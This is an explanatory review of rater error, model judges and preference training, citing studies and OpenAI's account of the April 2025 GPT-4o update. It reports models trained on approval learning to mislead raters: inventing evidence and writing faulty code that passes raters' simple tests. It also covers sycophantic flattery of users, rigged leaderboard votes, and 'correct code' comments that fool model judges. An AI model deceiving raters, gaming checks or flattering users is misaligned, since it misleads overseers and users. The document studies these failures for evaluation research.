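Labels alone can separate rater error from output quality only when few raters deliberately mislabel, because agreement between raters doesn't show which of them are right. On binary labels, two independent raters who are right 80 per cent of the time agree on 68 per cent of items, and so do two who are wrong 80 per cent of the time. The analyst therefore has to assume that most raters do better than chance. The software described in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023) does this by starting from a weak assumption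 that each rater is right 60 per cent of the time.

The other assumption, that raters make their mistakes independently, often fails. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine model judges provided only about as much information as two independent ones, because they tended to fail on the same items. On one of the paper's four data sets, the Dawid–Skene method did worse than a simple majority vote. When several judges share a mistake, their agreement makes each of them look accurate, so the method gives them more weight and gives less to a judge who correctly disagrees. The same could happen with human raters if confident answers mislead all of them.

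### Biases that every method counts as quality

Like agreement coefficients, these methods compare raters with one another, so they treat a shared bias as output quality. If every rater favoured long answers, generalizability theory would include that preference in the variance between outputs. A Rasch model would add it to θ, and no rater would look severe. The Dawid–Skene method would give the most weight to the raters who favoured long answers most consistently.

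Kishore built such a bias into his simulation, in which three model judges and three people scored 120 short texts by language learners. Only the models gave extra credit for length. Their combined scores passed the usual checks, with a reliability of 0.93 and a correlation of 0.88 with the average human score. The bias appeared only when Kishore compared the gap between model and human scores with the length of each text. For every additional standard deviation of length (about ten words), the models' scores rose by 0.23 points relative to the human scores. If the people had shared the bias, the gap would have stayed the same at every length, and this check would have missed it.

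*CARE* (2026) tries to model such influences directly by accounting for factors, such as verbosity, that affect all the judges at once. This can help when the ratings reflect more than one shared factor. But if raters consistently reward both correctness and length, the ratings alone aren't enough to identify which of the two is quality. Identifying it requires ground truth or an experiment that changes only the length.

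## Using the ratings to train and rank models

Errors that remain in the ratings carry over into the rankings and models developers build from them. Random error mostly makes differences look smaller, and more data can usually make up for it. A bias the raters share can grow during training until the model shows it much more strongly than they did.

### Careless and hostile votes

Suppose voters who read the answers prefer model A to model B 70 per cent of the time. If 30 per cent of all votes are cast at random, A's recorded win rate is 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 50 = 64 per cent. On the chess-style Elo scale, A's lead shrinks from 147 points to 100. A still ranks higher, but showing this with the same confidence takes about twice as many votes.

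Random votes can also change the order of closely matched models. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers replaced 10 per cent of about 55,000 Chatbot Arena votes with random ones. Two of the three models they followed moved by five places. Random votes don't favour any model, so these models were probably very close to their neighbours in the ranking. Careless votes are hard to remove because a random vote looks like a sincere vote on two nearly equal answers.

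*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) reports that removing three in every 100,000 of Chatbot Arena's votes can change which model ranks first. The researchers chose the most influential votes to remove, so losing the same number at random would seldom matter. But first place means little when the leaders are this close. Leaderboards for image tasks, web design and search were similarly fragile.

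Someone who wants to promote a model can try to rig the votes used to rank it. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) ran simulations with about 1.7 million past votes and found that a few hundred rigged votes could raise a model's rank. Hiding the models' names gives limited protection, because *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found that an attacker could identify with high accuracy which model had written an answer. Both studies simulated the attack, so they don't show that anyone has carried it out.

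Proposed defences against vote rigging include making voters log in, limiting how often they can vote and looking for suspicious voting patterns. Arena already ignores votes cast after it reveals the models' names, but a voter who recognises a model from its answers can still cast a rigged vote. Arena's corrections for style and screen position deal with honest voters' biases, so they wouldn't remove rigged votes.

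### Random errors in training data

Researchers measure the effect of random errors on training by reversing some of the preferences in a data set. A coin-flip label is wrong half the time, so reversing 30 per cent of labels does as much damage as replacing 60 per cent with coin flips.

Most of these experiments use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on preferences without a separate reward model. In *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024), a model's answers to planning tasks beat a reference model's 48 per cent of the time before DPO. After DPO, they won 83.0 per cent of the time with 10 per cent of labels reversed, 81.5 per cent with 20 per cent reversed and 79.6 per cent with 30 per cent reversed. Tripling the share of reversed labels therefore reduced the improvement by only about a tenth.

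An experiment in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) found greater damage. As the share of reversed labels rose from zero to 40 per cent, the trained model's accuracy at telling preferred answers from rejected ones fell from 63.6 to 55.2 per cent. Chance is 50 per cent, so the model lost most of its advantage over guessing. The two experiments used different tasks and measures, but in both the model still learned something in the right direction.

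A developer who knows the error rate can correct for it. In the leaderboard example, 30 per cent of votes were coin flips, half of which would reverse the vote, so the error rate was 15 per cent. A's recorded win rate was 64 per cent, so its true rate is (0.64 − 0.15) / (1 − 2 × 0.15) = 0.70. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) applies this idea to training, assuming that errors are random and occur at a known rate.

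Real errors often depend on the output, as when raters wrongly choose the longer answer. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) simulates errors of this kind. Standard training deteriorated quickly, methods designed for random errors did somewhat better, and a method that learned which labels were likely to be wrong did best. But these errors were simulated, and in real ratings a mistaken preference for length can look the same as a justified one.

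Developers can also reverse the labels that conflict with a model's predictions. *RLTHF* (2025) did this for 25 per cent of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20 per cent in a set of summaries. Training on the altered labels improved the trained models more than training on the originals did. Many of the reversed labels were therefore probably wrong, at least by the standard used to judge the trained models. The same procedure would also erase a minority view that the predicting model had not learned.

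### Why training magnifies a shared bias

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse what happens when the reward favours agreement with users' false beliefs. The usual training objective seeks high rewards but penalises the model for moving far from its starting point. Its ideal solution reweights every possible answer:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(s × r)

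Here r is the answer's reward and s is the strength of the optimisation.

Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief in 30 per cent of its answers and corrects it in the rest. Raters have a mild preference for agreement, so every agreeing answer has a reward of 0.5 and every correction has a reward of 0. By the Bradley–Terry formula, raters would choose the agreeing answer 62 per cent of the time. The trained model can go much further:

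| Strength of optimisation (s) | Answers that agree with the false belief |
|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 30% |
| 1 | 41% |
| 4 | 76% |
| 10 | 98% |

The raters' preference stays the same throughout the table, but each increase in strength multiplies the odds of agreement again.

The same process makes corrections more common if raters reward truth more than agreement. If the starting model almost never accepts false beliefs, there is also little agreement to magnify. But average rewards can be misleading, because strong optimisation favours the highest-scoring answers. Shapira and colleagues show that a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can increase agreement even when corrections score higher on average. They propose subtracting just enough reward from agreeing answers to keep agreement from rising above its original level. This requires a reliable way to detect agreement.

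*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which training magnified the raters' bias. It used about 29,000 questions designed to trigger errors of reasoning, such as the sunk cost fallacy, and simulated raters who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. A model that copied these raters would have been right 25 per cent of the time. The trained model was right 1.8 per cent of the time, down from 42.4 per cent before training.

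### Training models to convince raters

The best-known experiment with human raters, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), tested whether training on human approval makes a model correct more often or just more convincing. It used two small models, Llama 2 for questions about long stories and DeepSeek-Coder for programming problems.

For each question, the model chose one of two answers and argued for it. The researchers trained it with two reward models, one built from people's judgements of such arguments and the other from Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they first watched how raters checked code. The raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers imitated them by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests.

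Raters then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the story. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own test cases. Both groups had practised first and earned more for correct verdicts. Ground truth for the answers came from people who had answered the questions without a time limit, and for the programs from an average of 34 tests each.

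| | Questions, reward from argument ratings | Questions, reward from Arena votes | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (percentage points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Change in correctness | Almost none | Almost none | Almost none |
| Raters' verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that raters accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

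In the first column, raters were wrong more than half the time. Those who judged programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests, so the errors did not come from reduced effort. The trained model had become better at inventing supporting evidence and keeping its arguments consistent. Its faulty programs were harder to read and more likely to pass the raters' tests. One passed all four of a rater's tests but only 26.8 per cent of the full set.

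Wen and colleagues also trained models on ground truth, rewarding only correct answers and programs that passed every test. Raters judged a random 160 of the original 250 items. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. Raters' acceptance of wrong outputs increased much less than it had with the imperfect rewards. This suggests that the imperfect rewards, rather than training in general, made the errors more convincing.

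The results for questions are less secure than they first appeared. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the training code cut the stories from an average of about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86 to 88 per cent of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models didn't receive the stories. The model therefore had little chance to learn the right answer and could improve its reward mainly by sounding persuasive.

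Chandna and colleagues reran the Arena-vote version of the experiment with the newer Llama 3.1, and gave both the model and the reward model the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas it had stayed near 50 in the original experiment. When they cut the stories again, the newer model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The original pattern therefore depended partly on the older model or on other details of the set-up.

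*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, was published with a reply from Wen and colleagues, who argue that shortened inputs are common in training. They say they withheld the stories from the reward model to imitate raters who have no time to check long documents. The second point is reasonable, since hurried raters often judge an argument without checking its source, but it doesn't justify hiding most of the story from the model that had to answer the question.

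The programming result has held up better. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun that experiment, but they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. They also collected no new human ratings, so the evidence that raters accept more wrong outputs after a model is trained still comes from two small models that are now several generations old. The effect may be a different size in current models, but raters who write only two or three simple tests are still vulnerable to programs that pass only simple tests.

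### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI saw a similar problem in ChatGPT, which had millions of users. On 25 April 2025, the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models, that made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's explanation.

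The GPT-4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The checks before release didn't stop the update. Standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to trust the users' response, a decision it later called wrong. Users' approval had also influenced the training, so the user trial was poorly suited to detecting a bias in that approval.

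OpenAI's account is an early assessment by the company responsible, and it doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs ratings. The update also changed how the model used newer data and its memory of past conversations. Still, the account fits the mechanism that Shapira and colleagues describe, and earlier experiments had found that raters often prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user tests look good.

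### Giving less weight to suspect judgements

Horter and colleagues tried to prevent magnification by making the reward model learn less from choices that looked biased. They added a number, β, to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(rA − rB)))

β represents how closely a choice follows the underlying rewards. If A's reward is two points higher, a rater with a β of 1 will choose A 88 per cent of the time, while a rater with a β of 0.1 will do so only 55 per cent of the time. A choice with a low β is weak evidence about the rewards, so it has less influence on training.

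Developers usually use the same β for every choice. Horter and colleagues instead had a language model estimate the probability, D, that a particular choice reflected a cognitive bias, and calculated β from it:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and k controls how sharply it falls. If θ is 0.5 and k is 10, a choice with a 20 per cent probability of bias gets a β of 0.95, and one with an 80 per cent probability gets 0.05. The estimate concerns the answer that the rater chose, so a rater who avoids a common fallacy keeps their full influence.

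This method raised the trained model's accuracy from 1.8 to 67.6 per cent when there were three biased choices for every sound one. When there were five, accuracy was 53.5 per cent. Using a lower β for every choice didn't help, presumably because it weakened both sound and biased choices.

These gains depended on how often the detector identified each bias. Accuracy improved by more than 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that it identified more than 85 per cent of the time, but by at most one point for the four that it identified less than 55 per cent of the time. The researchers had corrected the detector using 20 labelled examples of each bias.

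The experiment favoured the method because the raters were simulated and every question had a known answer. With real ratings, a detector biased towards confident or detailed answers would give full weight to raters with the same bias. The main comparisons were with fixed or random values of β. A tougher comparison would be to discard the human choices and train on the detector's own, since recognising the biased answer already gives considerable information about which answer is right. The method is promising for well-understood fallacies, but a developer should test the detector against ground truth before using it to overrule raters.

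### Testing whether a model can replace raters

Many developers go further and use model judges in place of raters. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a statistical test of whether this is justified. It needs at least three raters and usually 50 to 100 outputs that they have all judged. It works like this:

1. Leave out one rater.
2. For each output, check whether the model or the omitted rater agrees better with the remaining raters. Ties count for both.
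3. Test whether the omitted rater's advantage over the model is significantly smaller than a chosen margin.
4. Repeat this for every rater, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

The margin allows for a model being cheaper than human raters. Calderon and colleagues set it at 20 percentage points when comparing a model with experts, 15 with skilled raters and 10 with crowd workers.

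Suppose the omitted rater, Ana, agrees better with the others on 20 of 100 outputs, the model agrees better on 15, and they tie on 65. Ana does at least as well on 85 outputs and the model on 80, so her advantage is five points, with a standard error of about six. This is significantly below the 20-point margin but not the 10-point one, so the model succeeds against her only if she counts as an expert. A model can therefore pass while being slightly worse than the people it replaces.

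Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten data sets. On nine of these, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. None passed on MT-Bench, where experts compare two conversations with chatbots. Of the ten data sets, it is the closest to ordinary preference rating. The models date from 2024, so newer ones may do better. *AltRA-Test* (2026) extends the approach to projects in which different raters judge different outputs. It repeatedly replaces one human rating per output with the model's and checks that agreement doesn't fall too far. About 100 outputs are often enough.

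A model can pass either test even if its judgements are wrong. Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal judge in their test reproduces the raters' majority vote, or their average if they give scores. If all the raters choose the longer answer to every tax question, a model that does the same will pass with a perfect score, and one that finds the correct answers may fail. A judge validated against biased raters shares their bias and applies it to as many outputs as the developer can afford to rate.

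Disagreement among weak raters usually makes the test harder for a model to pass, but a model may also pass only because they were poor at the task. Calderon and colleagues therefore advise researchers to report the raters' agreement and qualifications with the result.

### Biases of model judges on code

Model judges also have biases that researchers can expose by changing parts of a program that don't affect what it does. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, took 2,000 human-written programs in five languages, half of them correct, and asked models whether each one worked. They then changed comments or variable names, or added unused functions, and asked again.

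Adding the comment "correct code" made model judges more willing to approve a program. On faulty Python programs, GPT-4o's approval rate rose from 37 to 49 per cent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 19 to 35 per cent. A comment that described the wrong task made them less willing, and the share of correct Java programs that GPT-4o recognised fell from 86.5 to 59.8 per cent. Long, meaningless variable names tended to make the judges more lenient. Asking them to write test cases before giving a verdict didn't remove the biases.

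These models have since been replaced, but the method is still useful for testing new ones. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) describes similar tests for comparisons of two programs, such as adding a long note that defends one program without changing its code, so that any change in the verdict must come from the note. Commercial models were also sensitive to order, which produced accuracy gaps of 8 to 24 percentage points in the developer choices that Mittal and colleagues studied.

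Different judges can also give quite different results. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three models judge 141 answers from a safety benchmark. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8 per cent of the variance in the average score, and disagreements between judges about particular answers added another 16.7 per cent. The wording of the prompt accounted for less than 0.5 per cent. In this study and another of political texts, error bars that ignored such differences were 53 to 70 per cent too small.

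Adding more answers doesn't reduce the error from relying on one judge. Using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49 per cent, at nine times the cost. But Messing notes that identifying the most accurate judge still requires ground truth.

For code, a developer can get that evidence with little effort by taking 400 programs that fail their tests, adding a comment claiming correctness to a random half, and counting how many the judge accepts in each half. If the judge accepts 35 per cent without the comment and 50 per cent with it, the comment raised acceptance by 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of about ten points. Giving the same programs to human raters would show whether they have the same weakness. A high rate of agreement between the raters and the judge could hide a weakness they share.
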